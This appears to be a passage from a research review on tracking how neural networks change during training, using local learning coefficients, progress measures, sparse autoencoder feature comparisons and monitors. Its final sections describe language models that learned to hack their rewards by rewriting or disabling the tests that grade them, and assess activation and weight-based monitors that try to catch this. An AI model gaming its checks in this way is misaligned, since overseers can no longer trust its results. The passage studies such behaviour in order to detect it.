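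With nβ at 1,000, an estimate of 329 means that regret was 0.33 higher on average during the walk than at the checkpoint. This increase is large, since the best possible return is at most 1, but the LLC is defined in terms of increases close to zero. The estimates are good evidence that later policies are more sensitive to changes in their weights, but they may be far from the true LLCs.

Estimating the LLC is also slow. One checkpoint took about five hours on a single graphics processor, while an entire training run took roughly three hours on a slightly older one. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a related measure of local volume that needs only a small number of samples. It also applies to networks that are far from a local minimum, as networks often are in the middle of training.

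### When the LLC changes but the behaviour does not

Elliott and colleagues tested whether rises in the LLC were simply rescaled falls in regret, in which case the LLC would add little information beyond the score. They compared the ratio of the two changes at successive transitions. Across the 23 runs with all three phases, the ratios differed by more than chance would explain (p ≈ 0.0001), so the relationship is not linear. But this test doesn't rule out a curved relationship in which regret still determines the LLC.

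The gradual fall in the LLC during the cheese phase, which occurred in every run, is better evidence because regret and the policy barely changed. Elliott and colleagues think training was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. The overall size of the weights increased steadily throughout training, so shrinking weights can't explain the fall.

They also estimated the LLC using only levels with the cheese in the top-left corner, where the corner and cheese policies both have zero regret. Even so, the estimate often spiked or changed direction when the mouse switched from one policy to the other. This result is the most relevant to finding hidden changes in an agent's goal, because both goals lead to equally good behaviour in these levels. But the estimates varied much more, within and between runs, than those using the full range of levels. Nobody has shown that an observer who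 didn't already know when the switch happened could detect it from these estimates.

A change in the LLC also doesn't show what has changed. The agent could have a new goal, a new way of finding the cheese or a simpler version of the same calculation. The researchers could interpret the mouse's staircases because they had already defined the three policies and could examine the mouse's moves in every possible state.

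Varying only some of the weights can help narrow down the cause. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 study that did this for individual attention heads in a small language model. The heads' LLC curves gradually separated during training, and heads with similar roles had similar curves. This led the researchers to a previously undocumented circuit for common word sequences. The method takes a lot of compute and has so far worked only on toy models. Elliott and colleagues suggest applying it to individual layers of a reinforcement-learning agent, where it might reveal internal changes that don't show in the policy.

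### Following a known mechanism back through training

Progress measures take the opposite approach, starting from the finished network. Researchers work out a mechanism there, then define a number that measures how complete it was at earlier checkpoints. The score for the winner-takes-all mechanism in the Sokoban network is a simple example.

The best-known progress measures come from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. This is the work on modular addition described earlier. The networks trained on 30% of all possible sums of two numbers modulo 113 and took around 10,000 passes through the data to solve the rest, a delayed improvement known as grokking. In the finished network they examined most closely, the algorithm represents each number as a set of angles, one for each of five key frequencies. It adds the angles and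 gives each possible answer c a score built from terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where a and b are the numbers to add and k identifies the frequency. The terms all reach their maximum together at the correct answer.

Nanda and colleagues based two measures on this finding. The restricted loss is computed using only the key frequencies, so it falls as the general algorithm improves. The excluded loss is computed with those frequencies removed, and measures how well the network does on the training examples without that algorithm. Both changed steadily before accuracy on new sums jumped. The researchers divide training into memorisation, formation of the general algorithm, and a cleanup in which the network loses its memorised answers. Accuracy jumped during the cleanup, after the network had learned the algorithm.

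A progress measure is much easier to interpret than the LLC because it measures a particular calculation, but it will miss any change that doesn't involve that calculation. The LLC could help researchers find the checkpoints worth studying in this detail.

### Predicting a change before it happens

Researchers have mostly used both approaches to explain changes they already knew about. In their survey, Barez and colleagues find that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective. They add that LLC curves in language models shift around known stages of development, but nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition.

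A warning sign can look more reliable than it is if it is tested only on runs where the predicted change happened. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) tests progress measures on four training runs, all of which clearly grokked. Such a sample can show how early a signal appears, but not how often it appears in runs that never improve. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) cites earlier work by the same author in which a sharp rise in the curvature of the loss began 600 to 1,600 steps before grokking. That lead time would be useful only if false alarms were rare.

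The choice of threshold matters too. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) describes experiments that disrupted the training of an image network. When the effects were gradual, an internal signal departed from its normal course about eight epochs (passes through the data) before accuracy did. The paper points out that the thresholds were set after the results were known and that each condition had only one run. The signal also didn't indicate whether the change would be good or bad, since in one case it departed before an improvement.

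Outside reinforcement learning, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) claims to predict when individual training runs will acquire a capability, with calibrated margins of error, a controlled rate of false alarms and a blind test registered in advance. One of its indicators, which needed no labelled data, looked promising at first but failed a confirmation test, a failure that retrospective evidence alone would not have exposed.

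For the mouse, a prospective test could use one group of runs to choose the LLC settings and the rule for raising an alarm. Researchers would then fix both and apply them to new runs, including some in which the mouse skips the corner phase or training ends before it changes its policy. At each checkpoint, they would estimate the probability of a transition within, say, the next 200 updates, using only information available at that point. Afterwards, they would count missed transitions and false alarms, measure how much warning each correct alarm gave, and check whether transitions forecast at 70% happened about 70% of the time.

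The forecast would also have to beat simpler methods. Elliott and colleagues found that the number of updates before the mouse moved from the up-left phase to the corner phase was approximately

−180 + 688α + 15/(1 − γ)

This formula was never off by more than 9.1% on the runs used to fit it, and it requires no information about the network. An LLC forecast would be worth computing only if it were more accurate than the formula on new runs, for example by predicting which agents with the same settings would change early or skip a phase.

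It isn't clear that the LLC would give any warning. In the published runs it rose during the transitions, and Elliott and colleagues don't report an earlier rise. The estimates are also slow. Even with all five walks running in parallel, each would take about an hour, and in that time an agent that kept training would complete another third of its run.

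## Comparing internal features across checkpoints in language models trained by reinforcement

The local learning coefficient can't show what changed between two checkpoints, and there is no obvious list of concepts to probe for in a language model that is learning to solve maths problems. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a list of features from the model's activations. But SAEs trained separately on two checkpoints produce different lists, which makes the checkpoints hard to compare.

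### Why feature numbers do not carry over

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the model's activations h into a longer list of feature activations z, most of which are zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in the space of activations, and these directions are the features. Training minimises

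‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |z_f|

where z_f is the activation of feature f. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second discourages the SAE from using many features at once. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest activations. Researchers then label each feature by reading the text on which it is most active.

This objective doesn't depend on the order of the features. Swapping features 12 and 40 leaves the reconstruction and the penalty unchanged, so feature 12 at one checkpoint may be unrelated to feature 12 at the next. Reordering the features usually doesn't solve the problem, because the two dictionaries don't contain all the same features. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds often share fewer than half of their features.

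SAEs can also divide the same information differently. A larger SAE may split a feature for "bank" into one for investment banks and one for river banks. A specific feature can absorb part of a general one. For example, a feature for words starting with S may fail to activate on "short" because another feature already covers that word. Someone comparing separately trained SAEs could mistake any of these differences for something the model had learned.

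### Three ways to match features

One remedy is to train an SAE at the first checkpoint, use it as the starting point for the SAE at the second, and continue this way through training. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier method of this kind, SAE-Track, and argue that it is badly suited to detecting new features because each SAE inherits its dictionary of features from the last. If the model develops a feature late in training, the SAE has to leave it out or give it an existing number, so that feature 12, for example, no longer means what it did at earlier checkpoints.

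A crosscoder is an SAE trained on several checkpoints at once. It reads the activations of every checkpoint on the same text and produces one shared list of features, but it has a separate decoder for each checkpoint:

z = ReLU(Σᵢ W_enc⁽ⁱ⁾ h⁽ⁱ⁾ + b_enc)

ĥ⁽ⁱ⁾ = W_dec⁽ⁱ⁾ z + b_dec⁽ⁱ⁾

Here i identifies the checkpoint, so each feature has one direction per checkpoint. Researchers compare the lengths of these directions. A feature looks new if its direction is long for the later checkpoint and has a length close to zero for the earlier one.

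That appearance can be false. The usual sparsity penalty for a crosscoder is

β Σ_f z_f (‖d_f⁽¹⁾‖ + ‖d_f⁽²⁾‖)

where d_f⁽ⁱ⁾ is feature f's direction for checkpoint i. Because the penalty grows with the length of each direction, training can reduce it by shrinking the direction to zero for a checkpoint that uses the feature only slightly. The feature then seems to belong to the other checkpoint alone. Barez and colleagues report that crosscoders trained with this kind of penalty do produce false new features, and that a TopK-style design may not remove them all. Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction that represents a concept, and current methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. Barez and colleagues recommend treating apparently new features as hypotheses that need further tests.

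Du and colleagues use a simpler approach called Fixed-SAE Track. They pool the activations from every checkpoint, train one SAE on the mixture and freeze it. Feature 12 is then the same direction at every checkpoint, and the training data include features that appear late. But if a feature exists only at the last of 13 equally represented checkpoints, it can appear in at most a thirteenth of the data, so leaving it out adds little to the SAE's training loss. If the direction that represents a concept rotates during training, one feature may seem to fade while another grows. Du and colleagues planned to test whether the method can detect new features on a synthetic task where the features are known in advance, but their paper reports no results. Training a second SAE on the last checkpoint alone would take little compute, and its features could be compared with the pooled dictionary to find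 any that the dictionary lacks.

### Thirteen checkpoints of a small maths model

Du and colleagues applied the method mainly to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on maths problems with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that makes above-average answers more probable. An answer received a reward of 1 if it was correct and inside the required answer tag or box, and 0 otherwise. They saved 13 checkpoints, one every 50 steps from step 0 to step 600.

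At each checkpoint they recorded the activations at layer 27, close to the output, on the last token of each problem, before the model had written any of its answer. The shared dictionary had 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time. For each feature f they averaged the activation over N problems and measured the change from the start of training to the final checkpoint T:

ā_f(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ z_{i,f}(t)

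Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0)

They call Δ_f the feature's drift. If a feature's average activation rises from 0.10 to 0.35, its drift is +0.25.

Most of the substantial change was in about ten features. Features in the separate dictionaries for layers 6 and 13 drifted less, by at most 0.013 compared with 0.060 at layer 27. Du and colleagues labeled each feature by looking at the generated tokens on which it was most active. The amplified features responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of mathematical notation, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. The suppressed ones responded to the people, objects and units in a problem and to connecting text. Choosing features by how closely they tracked the reward during training gave a similar list, including a paragraph-break feature whose correlation with reward was 0.93.

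The pattern partly held for other training algorithms. Across four of them, the features' drifts were positively correlated for every pair, with an average correlation of 0.42. GRPO and REINFORCE overlapped more in the features they suppressed than in those they amplified. Similar formatting features were the most amplified in models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

The drift measurements don't establish that reinforcement learning changes only formatting. The reward required the wrapper, which the original model used in only 9% of its answers, so training strongly favored changing the formatting first. Activations near the output on the last token of the problem probably also carry a lot of information about how the answer will begin. The drift would not include changes that arise only while the model works through a problem. The SAE also leaves 52–54% of the variance in the activations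 unexplained, and the method can't describe changes in that part.

How small the changes were is also hard to judge. The largest drift in the layer comparison is 0.060, at layer 27, but a comparison of training runs lists drifts of up to 0.81. Du and colleagues don't explain the difference, which may come from using different dictionaries.

Du and colleagues describe the change as gradual, but they report that about 86% of the amplification happened within 50 steps. They saved a checkpoint only every 50 steps, so most of the amplification fell between the first two checkpoints, and the data can't show whether it was smooth or sudden. The set of active features kept changing slowly afterwards. To study the early change, researchers would need to save checkpoints every few steps at the start of training.

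Some independent evidence supports the finding that formatting changes early. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with separate rewards for formatting and accuracy. The formatting reward rose quickly, while the accuracy reward rose more slowly and then levelled off.

### Steering the base model, and the 80% figure

To test whether the amplified features cause the improvement, Du and colleagues added their directions to the activations of the original model, also called the base model:

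x′ = x + α Σ d_f

where the sum covers the amplified features and α sets the strength. They graded the answers in two ways. Strict accuracy requires a correct answer in the wrapper, as the reward does. Lenient accuracy ignores the wrapper and checks only the answer.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base model, α = 5 | 7.5% | 25.0% | 31.7% |
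| Base model, α = 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Base model, α = 15 | 11.7% | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Base model, α = 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

At α = 10, steering did about as well as reinforcement learning on all three measures, and adding random directions did not produce the same peak. The published margins of error imply that the test had about 120 problems, so reinforcement learning added about 15 correct answers under strict grading but only about four under lenient grading. Most of the strict gain came from the model putting answers it could already find into the wrapper.

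Du and colleagues claim in their abstract that steering recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but they don't show how they calculated this figure. The natural formula is

recovery = (steered − base) / (trained − base)

For strict accuracy at α = 10, this gives (19.2 − 5.0) / (17.5 − 5.0), or about 114%. The same formula gives 115% for use of the wrapper and 176% for lenient accuracy. At the other strengths, strict accuracy gives 20% at α = 5, 54% at α = 15 and a negative figure at α = 20. None of these is close to 80%. The results support a looser claim, that the best of the four strengths roughly matched a short training run, though the margins of error are wide.

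Steering worked much less well for reasoning. Du and colleagues selected features that seemed to be involved in arithmetic, partly because they were highly active when the base model produced one of its rare correct answers. Deleting these features from the trained model cut lenient accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 20.8% to 11.7% on the harder MATH-500. Deleting a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and deleting random sets of the same size had almost no effect.

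The trained model therefore depends on the arithmetic features, but adding them to the base model did not reproduce the gains from training. The best attempt gained 6 percentage points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues found that the features stayed active in the trained model while it wrote an answer, but faded in the base model. They suggest that reasoning depends on a computation the model has to sustain, which adding a fixed direction can't supply. The failure to reproduce the gains could mean that training built something new, or only that the intervention was too crude to bring out an existing ability.

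### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

The same methods can help separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of further training in general. The usual comparison is with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce written solutions. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of training on the same base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, with the same 47,000 maths problems. The reinforcement runs rewarded correct final answers, while the supervised runs used full solutions written by a larger model.

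Both methods improved the models' maths, but they had different effects on other subjects. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 77.6% before training, 76.1% after reinforcement learning and 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning. The smaller model started at 20.1%, close to the 20% expected from random guessing, and reached 50.5% with reinforcement learning, while supervised fine-tuning left it at 19.6%. The smaller model may therefore have known many of the answers before training but lacked a reliable way of giving them.

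Shi and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of the models. To measure how far a feature belongs to the tuned model rather than the base model, they used the relative length of its two directions:

‖d_tuned‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖)

A score of 0.5 means the models share the feature equally, and a score near 1 means it appears only in the tuned model. Most features scored close to 0.5 after either kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning also produced many features with scores above 0.8, while reinforcement learning produced few. A crosscoder trained on all three models together showed the same pattern, this time using a single dictionary for both comparisons.

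Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training method, but two other differences between the runs could explain some of it. Only the supervised runs had the larger model's solutions to imitate, and their learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 50 times higher. Crosscoders can also produce false new features, which may have inflated the counts.

Rajani and colleagues used the same two learning rates and describe the difference between them as an important confound. They compared 20 checkpoints from each method and found that supervised fine-tuning changed the model's output probabilities early and strongly, while reinforcement learning changed them slowly and less overall, and also changed the weights less. When they tried a higher learning rate for reinforcement learning, training became unstable and the model did worse than before. One way to reduce the confound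 would be to compare checkpoints whose outputs had moved equally far from the base model's.

Shi and colleagues also followed features through training, using a separate crosscoder for each of five checkpoints per method. At each checkpoint, they listed the 50 features most specific to the tuned model. Many features stayed on the list under supervised fine-tuning, but under reinforcement learning there was almost no overlap between neighbouring checkpoints until late in training. They conclude that reinforcement learning keeps reorganising the model's features.

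This conclusion is weak because of the matching problem. Shi and colleagues warn that the same feature number can refer to different features in different crosscoders, and they don't explain how they matched features between checkpoints. The overlap under supervised fine-tuning suggests that some matching worked. But reinforcement learning changed the models so little that few features were strongly specific to the tuned model, and small differences between crosscoders could easily have reshuffled the top 50. A single crosscoder trained on all the checkpoints would be a better test.

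### Features that seem to help on other tasks

Shi and colleagues then looked for features that might explain why reinforcement learning on maths helped with other subjects. For each of five non-maths tests, they took the questions that the trained model got right and the base model got wrong. They scored each feature by how much more active it was in the trained model:

score_f = average of (z_f in the trained model − z_f in the base model)

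They kept features that scored at least 20% of the highest score on every test. This left 50 features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one.

Setting these features to zero made the trained models fail on 14–46% of the selected questions, depending on the model and the test. Setting them to a high fixed value in the base models made those models answer 13–56% correctly. The features also affected results on two tests that Shi and colleagues had not used to choose them. On one of these, PIQA, which tests physical common sense, zeroing the features made the trained models fail on 12–18% of the selected questions, and amplifying them let the base models answer 28–33% correctly.

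These results are less convincing than they look. On the selected questions, the trained model starts at 100% and the base model at 0%, so any disturbance can only lower the first score and raise the second. PIQA questions have two answers, so any intervention that changes a wrong answer makes it right. OpenBookQA questions have four, so a model that switched at random from a wrong answer to one of the other three would be right a third of the time. With the features amplified, the base models answered 36% and 13% of those questions correctly. The larger model's 56% on a science test is harder to explain by chance. Shi and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen features and no results on the full tests, where a disturbance would also turn right answers into wrong ones.

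### Existing ability or new ability

Du et al. and Shi et al. both conclude that reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities the base model already has, which is often called elicitation. The standard way to test this is to sample many answers to each problem from the base model and compute pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

Du and colleagues used this test on a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They found 29 GSM8K problems that the trained model got right but the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token. The base model's pass@k on these problems was 23.5% for one sample, 78% for eight and 100% for 64, so it could already reach a correct final answer to all 29. But nearly one in four of its samples was correct, so the result does not show what happens on problems that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts,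 or never.

Du and colleagues also gave the base model a few worked examples in its prompt, without training it. This raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% achieved with reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after reinforcement learning. Better prompting can therefore account for nearly all the gain from reinforcement learning on the easier problems but only about a third on the harder ones, though a better prompt might close more of that gap.

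Du and colleagues concluded that the main run had levelled off because its learning rate was falling towards zero. They restarted from a checkpoint on the plateau and trained for another 2,000 steps at a constant rate. Lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, up from 30.0% at the start, and use of the wrapper reached 98.3%. The starting figures are close to those of the base model, so the 10.8-point rise probably covers all of training, not just the extra steps. Du and colleagues call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. They don't report whether the base model could have solved the extra problems with enough samples, so the gain could still come from elicitation.

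*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider evidence, which is also mixed. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models catch up with trained ones when each model gets many attempts at a problem (large k), but Liu and colleagues found that trained models could produce solutions absent from the base model's samples. Hu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities by teaching it to combine basic skills, if it already learned those skills in earlier training. They also cite evidence that base models already contain activation directions for backtracking, and that training mostly changes when the model uses them.

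With chess, researchers can control everything a model learns before reinforcement. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and finally by reinforcement on puzzles. Reinforcement consistently raised pass@1. Pass@16 rose sharply at first in a model with 20 million parameters, but hardly changed in the larger ones. On easy puzzles, reinforcement mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes made a correct move likely when the model had almost never chosen it before, but it also strengthened wrong moves. These gains and losses may partly cancel in the average, so a flat pass@16 curve doesn't rule out that the model learned new correct moves.

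A model's existing knowledge also limits how much reinforcement can improve it. Shen and colleagues could predict performance after reinforcement from how well the model predicted human games beforehand. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) describes general language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that stopped improving at chess puzzles during reinforcement. Training them first on 1,000 examples of chess reasoning from a stronger model did not raise the level at which they stopped, which suggests that they lacked knowledge of chess rather than the ability to reason.

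AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can do more than bring out existing abilities. It learned chess from random weights, although it also had search and far more practice than these language models. Elicitation is a good description of short training runs on problems that the base model sometimes solves, but that description becomes less certain as training gets longer and the problems get harder.

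### From short maths runs to long tasks

None of these studies examines the features of a language-model agent trained on long tasks, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program. The chess puzzles come closest, because the model has to respond to an opponent's moves and earns a reward only if every move is correct. But Shen and colleagues analysed the moves and written reasoning of the chess models, and did not train SAEs on those models.

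Elicitation is also harder to distinguish from new ability in long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it completes the task in about 0.5% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes the task in about 61%. The 90% model would have only a 28% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, so pass@64 could make the improvement look like a new ability, even though the model had only become more reliable at steps it could already do. This distinction matters less to someone relying on the agent than the change in what it can complete.

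Fixed-SAE Track would need changes before it could follow such an agent. The last token of a maths problem is a convenient place to compare checkpoints because every checkpoint receives the same text. In a long task, the important decisions come after the agent has acted and seen the results, and different checkpoints reach different situations. Researchers could record some attempts, replay them through every checkpoint and measure drift at the same decision points. They would also need to test the features by intervening at several stages of the task, since Du and colleagues' arithmetic features mattered throughout an answer and could not be replaced by a fixed addition.

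The findings may also depend on model size. Du and colleagues saw similar formatting features in all three of their model sizes, but their deletion experiments gave clear results only in the smallest and were inconclusive at 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. An agent's early training might likewise amplify features for the required format, such as the syntax for calling a tool. If so, the first large changes in its features would reveal little about what it learns to do later in training.

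## Watching for reward hacking from inside during training

A reading of a model's internals is hard to judge when nobody knows what the model has learned. Reward hacking, where a model obtains reward in a way its designers did not intend, is a useful test because researchers can set up tasks where they know which answers are hacks. When a model hacks its reward, the reward rises or holds steady while the intended behaviour gets worse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the training score was about 0.50 while exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

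*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a task that makes hacks easy to count. The model has to combine some numbers into an expression that equals a target, but it can also edit the program that tests its answer. The proxy reward, which training uses, is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which the model never receives, is 1 if the expression is correct. A hack is any answer with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

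A monitor also has to avoid flagging honest answers. Suppose 1% of answers are hacks, and a monitor catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. Out of 10,000 answers, it flags 90 hacks and 495 honest answers, so about 85% of its alarms are false. Measuring how often a monitor flags honest answers requires honest training runs as well as hacking ones. Khalifa's testbed produces both. Of eight models trained directly by reinforcement learning, two learned to hack and the other six got better at the task.

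### Reading activations while a model answers

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on a public dataset of reward hacks. The dataset pairs everyday tasks and their grading rules with answers that exploit those rules. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) gives the example of a thank-you note graded by counting phrases like "grateful". Wilhelm and colleagues also trained control versions on ordinary instructions, and mixed versions in which 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the examples were hacks.

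The monitor passes the activations through sparse autoencoders and then a linear classifier, which estimates the probability of hacking for each token at each layer. It averages these probabilities over all tokens and layers, and reports a hack if the average is at least 0.5.

The classifier's training labels record which model produced the activations. Every token from the hacking model counts as a hack, even in an honest answer, so the classifier could learn other traces of the fine-tuning data. As a check, Wilhelm and colleagues compared the monitor's verdicts with GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers. They report F1 scores, which combine missed hacks and false alarms:

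F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of hacks caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of hacks missed. The score was 1.00 for the control models, 0.76–0.95 for the mixed models, which the monitor had not seen in training, and 0.78–0.96 for the models trained only on hacks.

An F1 of 0.76 could mean that the monitor caught every hack but about 39% of its alarms were false, or that it raised no false alarms but missed about 39% of the hacks. These scores also test a verdict that averages over the whole answer, so they don't measure how well the monitor works partway through. When the models reasoned before answering, the signal was strongest early in Llama and late in Qwen, so a monitor that stopped reading early would suit Llama but not Qwen.

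These models learned to hack by imitating examples, not by reinforcement. The experiment therefore does not test whether the monitor would recognise hacks that a model discovers for itself, whether the monitor's signal would rise before hacking became common, or whether the monitor would keep working as reinforcement changed the network.

Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of hack differ. Khalifa and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model that had seen examples of hacking before reinforcement learning almost always cheated by disabling the test. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone always changed the target to a number it could reach. The models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

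### A shortcut direction in runs that learn to hack

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied reward hacking that emerged from reinforcement learning. They trained Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard programming problems. An answer earned 0.5 points if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also rewrite the tests, although nothing in the prompt suggested this.

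Both models went through the same three phases with each of five random seeds. For about the first ten steps, they rewrote the tests in many answers but still failed, because the new tests checked the model's own faulty solution. The models then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly until about step 25. After that they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that pass regardless of what the solution does.

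Wu and Tang concluded that the models returned to hacking because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. When the researchers made the problems easier, Phi kept solving them honestly, but Llama still returned to hacking. When they limited how many correct answers could count towards each update, both models returned to hacking sooner.

To look inside the models, they wrote 80 pairs of everyday sentences for each of three concepts: taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated. The sentences in a pair differ only in whether they express the concept. The direction for a concept is the average difference in activations over N = 60 pairs:

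d = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

They kept the other 20 pairs for testing, and each direction sorted all of them correctly. An answer's score is h·d, the projection of its activations h onto the direction d.

The average shortcut score rose with the hacking rate and stayed flat in runs where the model couldn't edit the tests. The score separated hacks from other answers with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97, meaning that a randomly chosen hack scored higher than a randomly chosen other answer 97% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style had AUCs of 0.51–0.57. Those for deception and awareness of evaluation followed hacking much less closely than the shortcut score did.

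The shortcut direction came from sentences with no code in them, so it can't simply reflect what a rewritten test looks like. It also hardly changed during training. Wu and Tang recomputed it in the trained models and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, though they checked this only on the everyday sentences, not on code. However, an AUC doesn't give the false-alarm rate at any particular threshold, and the score rose alongside hacking rather than before it. These hacks are also easy to identify by reading the code, which is how the researchers could label them.

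A similar direction can be an unreliable monitor in another model. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used everyday stories with no examples of hacking to find a direction that represents a task going badly. As three models worked on impossible or difficult coding tasks, activity along this direction rose over the turns before a hack. Subtracting a moderate amount of it reduced cheating in Qwen, but subtracting more made the model interpret failing tests as passing. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal separated runs with hacks from honest successes but not from honest failures, so a monitor based on it would raise false alarms when that model failed honestly.

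### Using the shortcut score to change the reward

Wu and Tang also used the shortcut score during training. Before GRPO compared a group of answers to the same problem, they reduced the reward r of any answer whose shortcut score was above the group's average:

r′ = r × (1 − α·σ(z)), if z > 0

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds the average, σ maps z to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

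At the strength they used, α = 2, what they call a discount turns a positive reward negative whenever z is positive, because σ(z) is then more than 0.5. A hack worth 3.5 points with a score one standard deviation above average ends up with about −1.6. An honest answer with the same score loses the same proportion of its reward.

The description of the method also contains a mistake or an omission. As described, the method takes the score from the last token of the prompt, but all the answers in a group share the same prompt, so their scores would be identical and the penalty would always be zero. The working version presumably takes the score from the answers.

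The table compares this penalty with two alternatives. One removes the shortcut direction from the activations while the model writes its training answers. The other penalises answers that a language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, classifies as hacks. After training, Wu and Tang measured hacking when the model had access to the tests, and the share of problems it solved without that access.

| Training | Phi: hacks | Phi: solved | Llama: hacks | Llama: solved |
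|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests editable, no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction removed during writing | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from the text judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Penalty from the shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Tests never editable, no intervention | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The shortcut score did better than the text judge in both models, but the table gives one figure per condition and no margins of error. The researchers chose α by comparing results on Phi, and gave the judge only a general prompt. In two Qwen3 models already trained with reinforcement learning, the penalty cut hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% in one and from 75.2% to 16.0% in the other.

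False alarms did little harm in this experiment. When the tests weren't editable, the penalty still reduced the reward for honest answers with above-average scores, but Phi solved 15.0% of problems with the penalty, compared with 15.2% without it, and Llama's result didn't change.

The penalty's success depends on the standard used to judge it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a model as hacking if its exploits outnumber its correct answers, or if its accuracy falls below half the base model's. After the penalty, the two Qwen3 models would probably not count as hacking under the first condition, but Phi and Llama probably would, since their hacking rates are still at least twice the share of problems they solve.

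### A change in the direction of weight updates

The methods so far need examples of hacking or a description of it. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, looked for a sign of hacking in the weights that needs neither. For each weight matrix, they took the total change since the start of training,

ΔW_t = W_t − W_0

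and used singular value decomposition to split it into separate directions, ordered by how much of the change each one accounts for. They then compared the main output direction u at steps 20 and 80:

similarity = |u₂₀ · u₈₀|

A value of 1 means training kept changing the matrix in the same main direction, and a value near 0 means that direction changed almost completely.

They applied this to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learning maths from prompts that contained a loophole. In a clean run, the similarity averaged around 0.8 across layers for nearly every type of weight matrix. In the hacking run, the average was roughly 0.2 lower, and the similarity in the worst layers sometimes fell below 0.1. Using the top five directions instead of one gave a similar gap.

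This shows that the two runs differed, but not that the measure could have given an early warning. The hacking run's proxy reward had levelled off near 0.9 by about step 50, so the second reading came after the model had learned to hack. The paper, a self-described preliminary study, gives no alarm threshold or false-alarm rate. A model that isn't hacking might also change direction when it moves from learning one skill to another. Researchers would need many clean runs, with readings every few steps, to find out how often this happens.

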